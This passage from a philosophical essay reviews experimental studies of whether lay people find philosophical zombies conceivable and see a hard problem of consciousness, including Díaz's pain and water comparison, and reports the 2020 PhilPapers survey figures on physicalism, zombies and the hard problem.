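The wording of the story also makes the results hard to interpret. Participants had to say what a copy made by future scientists would be like. Chalmers expects that a real copy would be conscious, so people could give his answer and still find zombies conceivable. The phrase "all is dark inside" was meant to prevent this, but the researchers found in another study that people can take it to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings". Fischer and Sytsma answer that when the philosopher Anthony Peressini asked students more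 literally in 2014, only 12 per cent thought there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them with no inner experience. The intuition seems to be uncommon among people who haven't studied philosophy, though we can't tell from these studies whether studying philosophy reveals a possibility or makes people imagine one.

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021), Díaz tested the comparison with water. He told 58 people online that every experience of pain involves activity in a particular brain region, and that every sample of water consists of H₂O. 81 per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain just is that activity. On average, they agreed about as strongly with the matching statements about water. In a second study of 64 people, 81 and 77 per cent agreed with the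 statements about pain, but people agreed more strongly with those about water.

The answers changed when Díaz told 60 new participants that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective and that people have debated how the two are related for centuries. Only 47 per cent now agreed that the brain activity fully explains pain, and 57 per cent agreed that pain is the brain activity. In a final study of 119 people, 41 per cent leaned towards the view that there is a gap and 48 per cent leaned against it. Those who thought the research was good, or that it left little to discover, were less likely to see a gap. People who were more reflective or more attentive to their feelings were no more likely to see one.

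Díaz concludes that people see a gap because they doubt the science, and that there is probably no hard problem. The first conclusion is uncertain, because people who already doubt that pain is brain activity may, for that reason, think less of research suggesting that it is. His measure of attention to feelings also included questions about whether it is essential to be in touch with one's emotions, but a person can know exactly how pain feels without caring much about that. The second conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Most people might fail to notice a real problem, and some of his participants may have taken "fully explained" to mean only that scientists had found the cause of pain.

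Other experiments raise the question of whether most people have the concept of experience that philosophers use. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people without philosophical training generally agreed that a robot could see red but tended to deny that it could feel pain. Most philosophers denied both. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended this work across cultures and argued that the philosophers' concept is not widespread. Critics reply that "seeing red" can simply mean detecting red, which a robot with a camera can do.

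If many people see no problem, illusionists and Papineau may have to revise their explanations. An illusion built into every human brain, or a confusion that comes from concepts everyone has, should affect nearly everyone. Irvine makes a similar point about the current answers to the meta-problem, but notes that there is very little evidence either way. Illusionists and Papineau could reply that the illusion or confusion appears only when people reflect on their experience. How many people see a problem matters less for Chalmers, because an argument can be sound even if few people find its premises obvious.

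### What philosophers believe

Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take part in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 did. Of those who answered the question about the mind, 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32 per cent towards non-physicalism. On zombies, 16 per cent said they are inconceivable, 37 per cent that they are conceivable but not possible, and 24 per cent that they are possible.

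Fewer philosophers answered the questions about consciousness. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about the results, puts support for functionalism at 33 per cent, dualism at 22 per cent, the identity theory at 13 per cent and panpsychism at less than 8 per cent. Less than 5 per cent chose eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism. Although functionalism was the most popular theory, 67 per cent denied that Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, and only 18 per cent thought it does.

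Sixty-two per cent of respondents said that there is a hard problem, and 30 per cent said that there is not. This is close to the two or three to one that Chalmers reported in 1996 from informal surveys. But PhilPeople's *Survey questions* lists only yes and no as choices. Those who said yes could include dualists, people who agree with McGinn, and physicalists who, like Papineau, think that the gap is real but comes from our concepts. Papineau's position may be fairly common, since "conceivable but not possible" was the most common answer about zombies.
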